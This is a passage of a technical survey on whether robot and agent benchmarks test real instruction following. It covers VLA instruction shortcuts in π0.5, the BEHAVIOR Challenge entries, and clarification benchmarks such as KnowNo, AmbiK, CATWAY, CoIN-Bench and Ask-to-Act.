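Suppose that in training the butter always sat on the left when the instruction asked for it. The robot is now asked for butter in a scene from the soup task, with the soup on the right and the butter at the back. A robot that acts on the scene alone goes right, to the soup. One that looks for the butter goes to the back. The robot might also go left, where the butter was in training, and close its gripper on whatever is there.

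OpenVLA-OFT and two other models followed the scene, which agrees with Xie and Alanwar's result. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and (in most episodes) π0.5, went to where the requested object had been in training. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. The words affect the movement, but they work like a task number that retrieves a memorized location. This shortcut could also explain many of the episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task in Xie and Alanwar's tests, since a robot that goes to the memorized location will often pick up a third object.

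Next, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models almost always went to the requested object's old location. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

They then examined π0.5's internal processing to test whether it had located the object after it moved. VLAs of this kind combine information through attention, which controls how much each part of the input draws on the others. When the object moved, attention from its name shifted to its new position in the image, where it was 6.4 times as strong as the image-wide average. The model had apparently located the object but usually still reached for the old position.

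The instruction can affect how π0.5 moves by two routes. Words can first mark the matching part of the image, which then guides the arm, or they can influence the arm directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately and counted how often the arm reached the moved object. Their count was stricter than before because it excluded places the model might have remembered from another task.

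| Change to π0.5 | Reached the moved object (200 episodes) |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Words can't reach the arm through the image | 0 |
| Words can't reach the arm directly | 64 |

The route through the image therefore helps the robot find the object, while the direct route steers it toward the remembered location. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct route. Ordinary LIBERO tests don't reveal the problem because both routes lead to the same spot.

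OpenVLA-OFT's 97% success rate in LIBERO-Goal shows that the robot distinguishes between ten sentences, and the paraphrase results show that it tolerates some rewording. Neither result shows that it links the words to objects in the current image, because everything in that scene stays roughly where it was in training. To test that, an experimenter needs to both change the instruction and move the objects.

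### Proposed remedies

Most proposed fixes compare the model's actions with and without the instruction, and increase the difference. LangForce does this during training. One branch of the model receives only the image, another receives the image and the instruction, and training rewards actions from which the instruction can be recovered. This raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.

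Zhan and colleagues make a similar comparison while the robot is running. Let $s(a \mid o, \ell)$ be the model's score for action $a$ given observation $o$ and instruction $\ell$, and $s(a \mid o, \varnothing)$ its score with no instruction. They replace the usual score with

$$s(a \mid o, \varnothing) + \gamma\,[\,s(a \mid o, \ell) - s(a \mid o, \varnothing)\,], \qquad \gamma > 1$$

so that the effect of the words counts for more. They also train the model on many paraphrases of each instruction. Together, the two changes raised π0's average success with destroyed or altered instructions from 52.4% to 82.2%.

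Part of that gain came with blank instructions, where the adjusted score alone raised success from 25.2% to 63.4%. This is odd for a method meant to make robots follow instructions. Zhan and colleagues count it as robustness, and it could be useful if an instruction got lost. But a robot that does the expected task without being told to is relying on the scene. A robot that relies on the scene alone should not average much above 77.5% across the four suites, because it can reach only about 10% on LIBERO-Goal.

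Zhang and colleagues argue that amplifying the whole instruction is a mistake, because it strengthens the pull toward the remembered location along with the ability to find the object. Their method adjusts the two routes separately. π0.5 builds each movement in small steps, and at each step the method changes the predicted direction $v$ to

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

where $v_g$ is the contribution of the route through the image and $v_d$ that of the direct route. They set $b$ to 1, which removes the direct contribution entirely. With moved targets on LIBERO-PRO's version of LIBERO-Object, π0.5 went from reaching the target in 22.0% of episodes to 52.6%, and its task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. It needed no retraining, although it still failed more often than not.

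A designer can also correct the data. Xie and Alanwar recommend training sets in which words and images each carry information that the other lacks. *InstructMove* does the same for a test set by requiring every scene to allow at least two actions.

### Task numbers in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, which ranks entries by a partial-credit score called the Q-score, shows how engineers handle language when they only want to win. The evidence is observational because the entries differ in their models, training data and computing budgets as well as in how they specify the task.

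Larchenko and colleagues won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge with a model that replaced the text prompt with 50 learned vectors, which they said technically removes the "L" from "VLA". The model scored 0.260 on the held-out test and fully completed 12.4% of episodes, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). The runner-up scored 0.251. The result shows that a model could win without text instructions, but not that vectors work better than text, because the team didn't test the same model with text prompts. They say they put winning ahead of careful comparisons.

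The organizers of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge released a plain-language description of each of that year's 100 tasks. Larchenko and colleagues still used learned vectors, and they deleted all but 256 of the 257,152 entries in the model's vocabulary. The remaining entries represent readings from the robot's body, such as joint positions. The deletion removed 526 million parameters that had played no part in training. On the previous year's 50 tasks, the Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, which the team attributes to longer training, more data and various improvements.

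Some stronger entries did use text. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed system, which received the task instruction, sometimes with a description of the current step. The system also received a learned vector for the task and used the task's identity to choose between specialized sets of weights. During training, He and colleagues left out the whole prompt 10% of the time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes another high-scoring system, which keeps the full instruction throughout. Using the task's identity also helped this system a lot. On a subset of 50 tasks, a single shared model scored 0.452, while models specialized by task scored 0.576.

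| System | How it specifies the task | Q-score | Episodes fully completed | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2025 | 50 learned vectors | 0.260 | 12.4% | Held-out |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026, learned model only | 100 learned vectors | 0.392 | Not given | Public |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026, as submitted | The same, plus a language-model agent on 14 tasks | 0.446 | 27.3% | Public |
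| He and colleagues, 2026 | Text and learned vectors | 0.615 | 41.2% | Held-out |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 2026 | Text, with models specialized by task | 0.641 | 45.4% | Public |

The table doesn't establish that text improves performance, because neither of the two highest-scoring systems has a reported test of the same model without its instructions. He and colleagues also used a larger model that had been trained to predict video. Their system would be well suited to a blank-instruction test. They sometimes withheld the prompt in training, so a blank one would be familiar to the model, and the learned vector would still identify the task.

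The GPT-6 Astra agent that Larchenko and colleagues used on 14 tasks did use language instructions. It practiced each task beforehand on training instances, with access to the task instruction, the formal definition of the goal, human demonstrations and notes from its practice on other tasks. It could also save and restore the scene and check which goal conditions held. During the contest it had only the official camera images, depth and robot state, and its frozen record of the practice session.

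On those 14 tasks the agent scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned model. The gap is partly due to selection, since the team picked tasks on which the learned model was weak and, in most cases, the agent had done better in trials. More important here, the agent knew the exact success conditions and had rehearsed meeting them. A person who says that the room feels stuffy gives an agent no success conditions and no chance to rehearse. The result is good evidence that a language model can plan and control a long household task, but not much evidence about whether it could work out an unstated goal.

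### A test for any benchmark

A benchmark's designers can retrain an agent with a number in place of each instruction, and run the original agent with blank instructions. Comparing both results with the original agent's performance on the normal instructions shows whether the benchmark measures instruction following.

| Result | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A blank instruction does as well | The scene gives the goal away | LIBERO-Object |
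| A blank does worse, but a number does as well | The agent must know which task to do, but needn't understand the words | Probably LIBERO-Goal with its original sentences |
| Both do worse | The content of the words matters | Probably HM3D-OVON's unseen categories |

If an agent does as well with either substitute as with the real instructions, the benchmark doesn't measure instruction following, however natural its sentences sound. It may still be a good test of grasping, planning or search.

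Testing a model with a blank instruction requires no new training, but a drop in the score can mislead. An empty string is an unusual input, and it may confuse a model that could have managed from the image. With blank instructions, π0.5's success rate fell by about a third in LIBERO-Object, where the layout was enough to identify the task. Training a second model without language, as Lian and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Leaving out some instructions during ordinary training would probably reduce it with much less work.

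Both comparisons also need a capable agent. If a robot succeeds in 5% of episodes with the right instruction and 5% with none, it may be unable to do the tasks.

Results are more informative when reported separately for each type of scene. In LIBERO, one suite tests instruction following heavily and the other three hardly test it at all. Training without language lowers the overall score by 25 points, which could be misread as a sign that the whole benchmark tests instruction following moderately.

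The same check would work for implicit requests in navigation. IntentionNav episodes that differ only in which of the four phrasings they use become identical when the request is removed, so testing each model without the request would take only 500 episodes.

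## Tests of whether an agent knows when to ask

An agent can follow instructions closely and still fail to notice when one is incomplete. Several benchmarks test whether agents notice, and require little or no searching. Most give a language model an instruction and a description of the scene, often just a list of objects, and score its single decision to act, ask a question or, in some tests, decline. Poor navigation therefore can't explain a low score. But someone has to decide beforehand which instructions deserve a question, and people disagree about that.

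### Missed and needless questions

An agent can fail to ask when it should, or ask when it doesn't need to. The asking rate, the share of instructions that prompt a question, doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Suppose an agent receives 100 instructions and should ask a question for 20 of them. The table uses invented counts and gives each needless question a penalty of 1.

| Agent | Questions asked | Missed | Needless | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 |
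|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Judges, high threshold | 10 | 11 | 1 | 56 | 12 |
| Judges, medium threshold | 30 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 14 |
| Judges, low threshold | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Asks at random | 30 | 14 | 24 | 94 | 38 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The agent with the medium threshold and the agent that asks at random both ask 30 questions, but the random agent misses seven times as many necessary questions. When the penalty for a miss is 5, the random agent does worse than an agent that always asks.

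The three "judges" rows show the same agent with different thresholds for how unsure it must be before it asks. Lowering the threshold from high to medium prevents 9 misses but adds 11 needless questions. The medium threshold is therefore better if a miss is five times as bad as a needless question, but worse if the two are equally bad, so no threshold is best for every home.

For software agents also, the asking rate alone doesn't show how well an agent judges when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods with similar asking rates on vague instructions can differ substantially in how often they correctly judge whether to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs its unclear cases with variants in which the agent should act, so an agent can't do well by always asking.

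### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

Many tests of whether an agent knows when to ask compare new methods with KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps for the robot, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model picks an option by letter, and the robot discards the options whose letters the model gave low probabilities. If one option is left, the robot acts, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

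KnowNo sets the cutoff by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples with known answers. The user first chooses an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$. For each of $N$ calibration examples, KnowNo computes 1 minus the score that the model gave to the correct option. It sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

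as $\hat{q}$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

Suppose the correct options in nine calibration examples scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a success rate of 80%, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest value of 1 minus the score is 0.70, so the cutoff is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.80 and the metal one 0.15, only the plastic bowl passes the cutoff and the robot acts. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.35, both pass and the robot asks. Raising the target to 90% lowers the cutoff to 0.10, and the robot then asks in both cases. A target of 95% would need a tenth calibration example, and there are only nine, so the robot has to keep every option.

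Conformal prediction guarantees that

$$P(\text{the correct option is among those kept}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

provided that the new situation comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new situations. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the particular set they had collected, so they used 400 examples and a slightly stricter cutoff. With 99% confidence, the guarantee then holds for every later situation drawn from that distribution, on average.

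To extend the guarantee to finished tasks, Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out any step it chooses. The last assumption failed in their office kitchen. With a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each kind of instruction. If 20% of instructions are ambiguous and the target is 80%, a robot could act wrongly on every ambiguous one and still meet the target. The guarantee doesn't limit needless questions either, since a robot that keeps every option and always asks also satisfies it. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favored certain answer letters regardless of the options, 87% of plans were still correct, but the asking rate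 rose from 67% to 86%.

KnowNo asked for help less often than a simpler rule that keeps adding options until their scores reach a fixed total. In the kitchen, the simpler rule had to ask in 81% of trials to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans. Without any help, 62% of plans were correct.

### AmbiK's pairs of kitchen tasks

KnowNo's test instructions are short, and its scenes contain only three or four objects. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built *AmbiK* as a harder test. It has 1,000 pairs of tasks set in kitchens that are described in text and contain about 23 objects on average. In one pair, the clear version tells the robot to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous version says only "a mug", and the kitchen has a ceramic one and a glass one.

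Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to know:

| Type | Share of pairs | Example | Should the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Which mug to use for the coffee | Yes |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Which appliance to use for toasting bread | No |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate can go in the microwave | No, though asking is more forgivable |

AmbiK draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers give as much information as the listener needs. Someone who orders a salad expects washed vegetables, and a person who wants them unwashed has to say so. More than half of AmbiK's ambiguous tasks don't call for a question, so a robot that asks about every gap in an instruction does badly.

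The tests covered KnowNo and several other methods, using four language models. Another of the methods, LofreeCP, also uses conformal prediction, but it estimates confidence partly from how often the model gives the same answer when prompted repeatedly. The table shows how often some combinations of method and model asked for help.

| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
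|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

None of these combinations asked noticeably more often about preferences than about clear tasks. KnowNo with Llama-3-8B did no better than chance at deciding when to ask. Another measure compares the two versions of each pair and counts how often the method kept more options for the ambiguous version. The best result was 44%, which a method could match by randomly varying the number of options it kept.

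But AmbiK probably makes the models look worse than they were. Two simple baselines each had the model name its most likely action. On clear tasks with GPT-4, one produced 69% of the keywords that Ivanova and colleagues expected in a correct answer, and the other produced none. Such a large difference between similar prompts suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. The models are also several generations old. The finding that these methods didn't tell the types apart is more reliable than any estimate of how well a current model would do.

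KnowNo had done much better on its own data. When Ivanova and colleagues reran it on that data with a version of GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 79% of tasks. LAP, a variant that also considers whether each action is possible, succeeded on 17%, and LofreeCP succeeded on 14%. But KnowNo asked for help on 85% of the tasks, so its high success rate depended heavily on the person answering.

### Deleting the object or the destination

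Matsnev (2026) tested newer models in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. The test adapts ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, by removing either the object or the destination from half of the task instructions. For instance, "put a mug in the cabinet" would become "put a mug somewhere". The agent can request clarification at any step. If something is missing, it receives the full instruction and continues.

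Earlier methods had the agent report one confidence score at each step. Matsnev points out that a low score could mean either that the task is hard or that the request is unclear, and only the second is a reason to ask. The new method has the agent rate the two separately and ask for clarification when its uncertainty about the request is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the table, precision (P) is the share of the agent's questions that it needed to ask, and recall (R) is the share of incomplete instructions that it asked about. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. The last row shows what an agent would score by asking every time if exactly half of the instructions were incomplete, and is not a result from the study.

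| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 48% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 59% | 93% | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74% | 61% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 56% | 74% | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 73% | 0.72 |
| Always asking | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

Average F1 was 0.68 with separate ratings, compared with 0.50 and 0.39 for two methods that use a single score. This is a clear improvement, but an agent that always asked would get 0.67. F1 doesn't count correct decisions to stay silent when the instruction is complete. The five models' accuracy, which does count them, was about 68%, compared with 50% for always asking, so the models had some ability to spot gaps in the instructions.

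GPT-5.1 hardly ever asked needless questions but missed about half of the gaps, while DeepSeek found nearly all of them but asked many needless questions. Lowering GPT-5.1's threshold to 0.25 raised its recall to 62% and lowered its precision by only 4 points. At 0.75, it almost stopped asking, and its recall was 4%. DeepSeek's precision rose to 80% at the highest threshold, but its recall also rose, which could not happen if its ratings had stayed the same. Each threshold was part of the prompt and needed a fresh run, so changing it may have affected the ratings. With about 100 tasks per run, some of the difference could also be chance.

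Better questions didn't reliably lead to more completed tasks. With separate ratings, the agents completed 37% of tasks on average, against 41% with either of the simpler methods. Most of that drop came from DeepSeek, which fell from 54% to 23%. Matsnev suggests that the extra ratings use up reasoning the model would otherwise apply to the task.

A test in which half of the instructions are incomplete also inflates an agent's precision, the share of its questions that are necessary. Ivanova and colleagues cite a finding that clarifications make up about 11% of exchanges when people follow instructions, and 4% of spontaneous conversation. An agent that catches 90% of gaps and asks needlessly about 15% of complete instructions would have a precision of 86% if half of the instructions were incomplete, but only 40% if one in ten were. The person living with the robot would probably find so many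 needless questions annoying.

### Requests that imply a tool

In some tests, "ambiguous" means that a request is implicit. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system for requests such as "I want to crack walnuts". The robot has to work out that it needs a hammer or, failing that, something heavy and rigid such as a thick book.

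AIDE has GPT-5 name a suitable tool and describe it. An object detector proposes matches in the camera image, GPT-5 picks one, and another model marks the part to hold and the part that performs the task. AIDE stores solved examples, indexed by the function the tool must serve, and can reuse them for similar requests about ten times a second without calling GPT-5 again.

The test had 400 request-scene pairs, half with generated images and half with real ones. Three people judged each result.

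| System | Right tool, generated scenes | Right tool, real scenes | Whole plan right, generated scenes | Whole plan right, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 94.5% | 95.0% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| MOKA | 81.5% | 88.0% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 50.5% | 78.0% | 29.5% | 33.5% |

AIDE leads MOKA, an earlier robot planner, by 34 points on the whole plan but by only 7 to 13 on choosing the tool, so most of its advantage comes from finding the right parts of the tool. MOKA could already work out what a request implied fairly easily. The requests may have been easier than those of real users, because GPT-5 wrote them and the test requests came from the same collection as AIDE's stored examples.

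When the tool wasn't detectable in the image, AIDE had to choose where to look, such as a fridge for a cold drink. It planned correctly in 64% and 65% of these cases, while no other system that could explore reached 15%. The test measures how well a system infers which tool meets a need and, to some extent, how well it explores. It doesn't score whether the system should have asked, so a high score doesn't show that a robot would notice when two tools are equally suitable and the person cares which one it brings.

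### Who decides that a request is ambiguous?

In AmbiK, an ambiguous instruction leaves a preference unstated; in the ALFWorld test, it has had a word deleted; and in AIDE, it doesn't name the tool. Ivanova and colleagues reject another usage, from the SaGC dataset, which counts "cook something delicious" as ambiguous. They argue that many dishes would satisfy that request, so the robot may not need to ask. The same objection applies to "put a mug somewhere", which Matsnev labels as a case where the agent should ask because the original task had a destination. A person who said those words might be happy with any shelf.

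Three members of the research team labeled AmbiK, and they agreed with one another more than 95% of the time. This shows that they applied their guidelines consistently, but not that the people giving the instructions would want the agent to ask a question.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reused AmbiK's preference tasks and set aside 55 pairs in which the candidates were interchangeable kitchenware that differed only in material or size. AmbiK's labels call for a question in all 55. Derner answered the ambiguous versions without seeing the labels, choosing to act on 45, ask about 9 and decline 1. An agent that always asked would score 100% by AmbiK's labels and 16% by Derner's answers.

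This doesn't mean that 82% of AmbiK's preference labels are wrong, because Derner selected these pairs as cases where a sensible assistant would just choose something, as he usually did. In a sample of 40 of the preference pairs he considered using, he agreed in 36 cases that the ambiguous version needed a question. He was also the only annotator. Still, the problem isn't confined to odd cases, since the ceramic and glass mugs that Ivanova and colleagues use to explain their dataset are the sort of pair he left out.

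Whether the robot should ask about the mugs depends on how many people care and how much. Suppose one person in five has a preference, and the robot picks between two mugs at random. It will disappoint someone in 10% of cases, so asking is worthwhile only if the question is less than a tenth as annoying as the wrong mug. The label "ambiguous" alone doesn't provide the numbers needed to calculate the value of a question. Dataset builders could supply one of them by asking several people about each instruction and recording what share would want the robot to check.

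### CATWAY's explicit costs

CATWAY, the method Derner proposes, puts those costs in a table that the robot's owner can change. It classifies an instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks something it needs) or unsafe. The robot can execute the instruction, ask or refuse.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
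| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Given a probability for each condition, CATWAY takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be ambiguous. The expected cost is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for executing and 0.9 for asking, so the robot executes the instruction. If the instruction is instead 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected cost is 2.0 for executing and 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. A single confidence threshold would treat both instructions the same way because each is 90% likely to be clear.

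CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times, then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk in one more answer. A statistical model turns these 11 answers into the probabilities. Derner fitted the statistical model on 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for all later tests. Those tests included two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, as well as TRUST-NAV, a set of home navigation instructions by other researchers. The tests used three small language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the average cost per instruction.

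| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Conformal rule | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Direct prompt | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The direct prompt asks the model whether to execute, ask or refuse. On the household instructions, its penalty was only slightly lower than the 1.02 that a robot would get by asking about everything. CATWAY's penalty was two thirds lower than the direct prompt's, although it asked only a little more often, at 29% against 23%. It also executed fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% against 92%. This caution lowers the overall penalty because executing an ambiguous instruction is penalized five times as heavily as asking about a clear one.

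The comparison favors CATWAY in some ways. The score is the same quantity that CATWAY minimizes, and the direct prompt doesn't mention it. CATWAY also had labeled examples, which neither prompt had, and used 11 model answers per decision, while the prompts used one. The conformal rule is a fairer comparison because Derner fitted it on the same household data. It applies KnowNo's approach to the four conditions, and outside the household set it did about as well as CATWAY. So there is good evidence that careful calibration works better than simply asking the model, but the evidence that CATWAY's calibration works better than conformal prediction is limited to the household instructions.

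CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models. The direct prompt executed only one in all its runs, so these instructions show little difference between the methods.

The extra ratings mattered because the ten classifications usually agreed. If all ten are "clear", a method that relies on them alone must still reserve some probability for the other conditions. Reserving about 4% for each gives executing an expected penalty of 1.17 and asking 1.00, so the robot asks. Because the method treats every unanimous "clear" vote the same way, the robot asks about all of those instructions. This happened with two of the six model set-ups, which never executed a clear instruction in any test. The ratings fixed the problem by distinguishing between instructions with identical votes.

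In AmbiK and CATWAY, the model reads a description of the scene instead of seeing it through a camera. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested agents that answer questions about their surroundings and should abstain when a question is ambiguous or lacks information. The agents often failed to recognize such questions. Larger models, different prompts and fine-tuning brought only superficial gains, because the models relied more on cues in the text than on what they saw. A model that asks sensibly when it reads "a ceramic mug, a glass mug" may therefore fail to ask when it has to spot both mugs in a real kitchen.

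## Benchmarks in which the agent must search or ask to find out what was meant

AmbiK gives the robot a list of everything in the kitchen, so if a request could refer to either of two mugs, both are listed before the robot decides whether to ask. In a full episode, the agent has to find the mugs itself, and the ambiguity may not be apparent until it finds the second one. It also has to reach the right object and stop in the right place. These added steps are closer to what a household robot would face, but they make failures harder to explain.

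### Finding something that meets the need

In demand-driven navigation, the agent can't ask questions, but it can search to narrow down which objects would meet the request. If someone is thirsty, the agent looks around the apartment to find out which drinks it contains. Wang and colleagues give the agent color images and 100 steps, but no map. When it stops, it must draw a box around its chosen object. A run counts as a navigation success if a suitable object is in view and close enough, and as a selection success if the box is also in the right place.

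Their agent's 16.1% success rate with new requests in new scenes counted only navigation. It selected a suitable object in just 6.0% of episodes. By contrast, MiniGPT-4, an early VLM, reached a suitable object in only 2.9% of episodes but selected one in 2.5%. Wang and colleagues noticed that it mostly turned on the spot and rarely walked anywhere. It could apparently tell what would meet a need if the object was already in sight, though 2.9% of episodes is a small sample for that conclusion. Current models would surely do better, but reporting both scores is still an easy way to separate exploring from recognizing a suitable object.

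A 2024 successor, MO-DDN, extended the task to needs that take several objects to meet. *CogDDN* kept to needs that one object can meet and fine-tuned a language model to match needs with objects, so that the model's suggestions would be closer to what users expect.

The 2026 benchmark *User-Centric Object Navigation* is built on household habits, so the search can also depend on who is asking. If someone reads in bed, for instance, their glasses may be on the nightstand.

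### Asking about one particular object

Like IntentionNav, the other interactive benchmarks accept only one object as correct, but they let the agent ask about it. DialFRED did this in 2022 for household tasks in single rooms, with 53,000 questions and answers. *VL-LN Bench* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DialFRED's simulated user could describe an object or give its direction, but couldn't confirm whether the agent had found the right one.

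In *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*, Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2024) moved the problem to whole apartments. Their benchmark, CoIN-Bench, has 1,649 episodes that start with a request such as "Find the picture". Each apartment has about five other objects of the same category. The simulated user is a vision-language model with a photograph of the target, so it can answer questions about the target's appearance but can't give directions.

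The agent AIUTA walks around until it detects a picture. A VLM describes the picture, and a language model asks the VLM follow-up questions and discards details for which the VLM's answers are uncertain. The language model then rates how well the description matches what the user has said so far. The agent stops at the picture if the match is good, walks on if it is poor, and asks the user a question only if the rating falls in between.

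AIUTA succeeded in 6.7% to 14.4% of episodes on the three test sets, with an average of fewer than two questions per success. VLFM, the navigation system it is built on, succeeded in at most 0.4% without dialogue. The lookalikes, which Taioli and colleagues blame for VLFM's low success rate, can't fully explain it. An agent that always reached some picture and stopped there properly would be right about one time in six, more often than AIUTA. VLFM must also have failed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of asking.

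*Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) tests question-asking without navigation. The agent gets a description of the target and sees a series of images, first several lookalikes made with an image editor and then the target. For each image, it can say "match" or "no match", or question a simulated user who can see the target. Gemini 3 Flash made 93% of these decisions correctly and got 89% of the series entirely right, asking roughly one question per image. Light-CoNav, a model small enough to run on a robot, made 45% of the decisions correctly.

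Light-CoNav scored 68% when the description included the object's color, surroundings and a distinctive feature, but only 6% when it gave just a category such as "bed", where asking mattered most. Zorzi and colleagues report that in the category-only case it tended to decide at once instead of asking. In full navigation episodes, where it always had the detailed description, it succeeded 10% to 14% of the time. A strong model can therefore resolve this kind of ambiguity well when it only has to look at pictures, but small models still have trouble with both asking questions and searching.

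### Yes-or-no questions in Ask-to-Act

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ask-to-Act, a task in which an agent receives requests like "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The home might contain two red cups, a white one and two green ones. The agent may ask only about an object's attributes, location or size, and a simulated user answers yes or no. The agent uses ready-made skills for walking and grasping.

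They trained a small model by reinforcement learning. At each step, it received the reward

$$r_t = r_1 \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} + r_2 \mathbb{1}_{\text{subgoal}} + r_3 \mathbb{1}_{\text{useful question}} - r_4 \mathbb{1}_{\text{over budget}} - r_5$$

where each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and $r_5$ is a small charge for every step. A language model with full knowledge of the scene worked out in advance which questions would help. If all the cups are on one table, for example, asking "Is it on the table?" earns nothing. The budget was normally $K$, the smallest number of questions that would identify the target.

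For testing, they combined success and economy in one score:

$$\text{ARS} = \frac{\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}}{1 + |q_{\text{relevant}} - K| + q_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Suppose $K$ is 2. An agent that succeeds after two relevant questions scores 1, and one that also asks a pointless question scores 0.5. An agent that asks one relevant question and then guesses correctly also scores 0.5, so a lucky guess lowers the score as much as a wasted question does.

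The table gives results in homes the agents hadn't seen. The last column is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed.

| Agent | Success | ARS | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples and a full text description of the home | 96.2% | 49.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o with examples and a description of what it has seen so far | 61.8% | 46.9% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
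| Small model, trained on example episodes | 48.2% | 46.9% | 1.5 |
| Small model, trained with the full reward | 89.8% | 63.2% | 2.6 |
| Small model, rewarded only for subgoals | 34.9% | 30.7% | 3.8 |

GPT-4o scored 34 points lower when it had to discover the contents of the home itself, although the requests and the simulated user were the same. Much of the difficulty of this clarification task was therefore in finding out what needed to be clarified.

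The model trained with the full reward did far better than the one trained on examples, but its successful episodes were less efficient. Their average score, which is ARS divided by the success rate, was 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the model trained on examples. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained models that were allowed more questions, and success rose with the limit. The full-reward model's success rate fell to 65.2% on harder tasks, which had more candidates to tell apart than those in training.

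### VL-LN

In VL-LN, from December 2025, the simulated user can say much more. An episode begins with a request such as "Search for the chair" in a scanned house that may have many chairs. The agent receives camera images and the distance it has moved, and it can ask a free-form question at any step. It succeeds if it stops within 0.25 m of an approved viewing spot for the right chair.

The simulated user knows the target's appearance and position and the layout of the whole house. GPT-4o sorts each question into one of three types, which determines the answer:

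- For a question about an attribute ("What color is it?"), GPT-4o answers from the object's records.
- For a question about the route ("Where should I go?"), a program computes the shortest path to the target and turns its first 4 m into directions, such as turning right at a brown table.
- For a question about a candidate ("Is this the right computer?"), the answer is yes if the target is in the center of the agent's view and within 3 m. Otherwise it's no.

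Huang and colleagues generated nearly 42,000 training episodes with a scripted explorer. At each choice, it usually went to the unexplored area nearest its last choice, but one time in ten it went to the area nearest the target. It asked about a random attribute at the start, about the route whenever it was about to head toward the target, and about a candidate whenever an object of the right category came into view.

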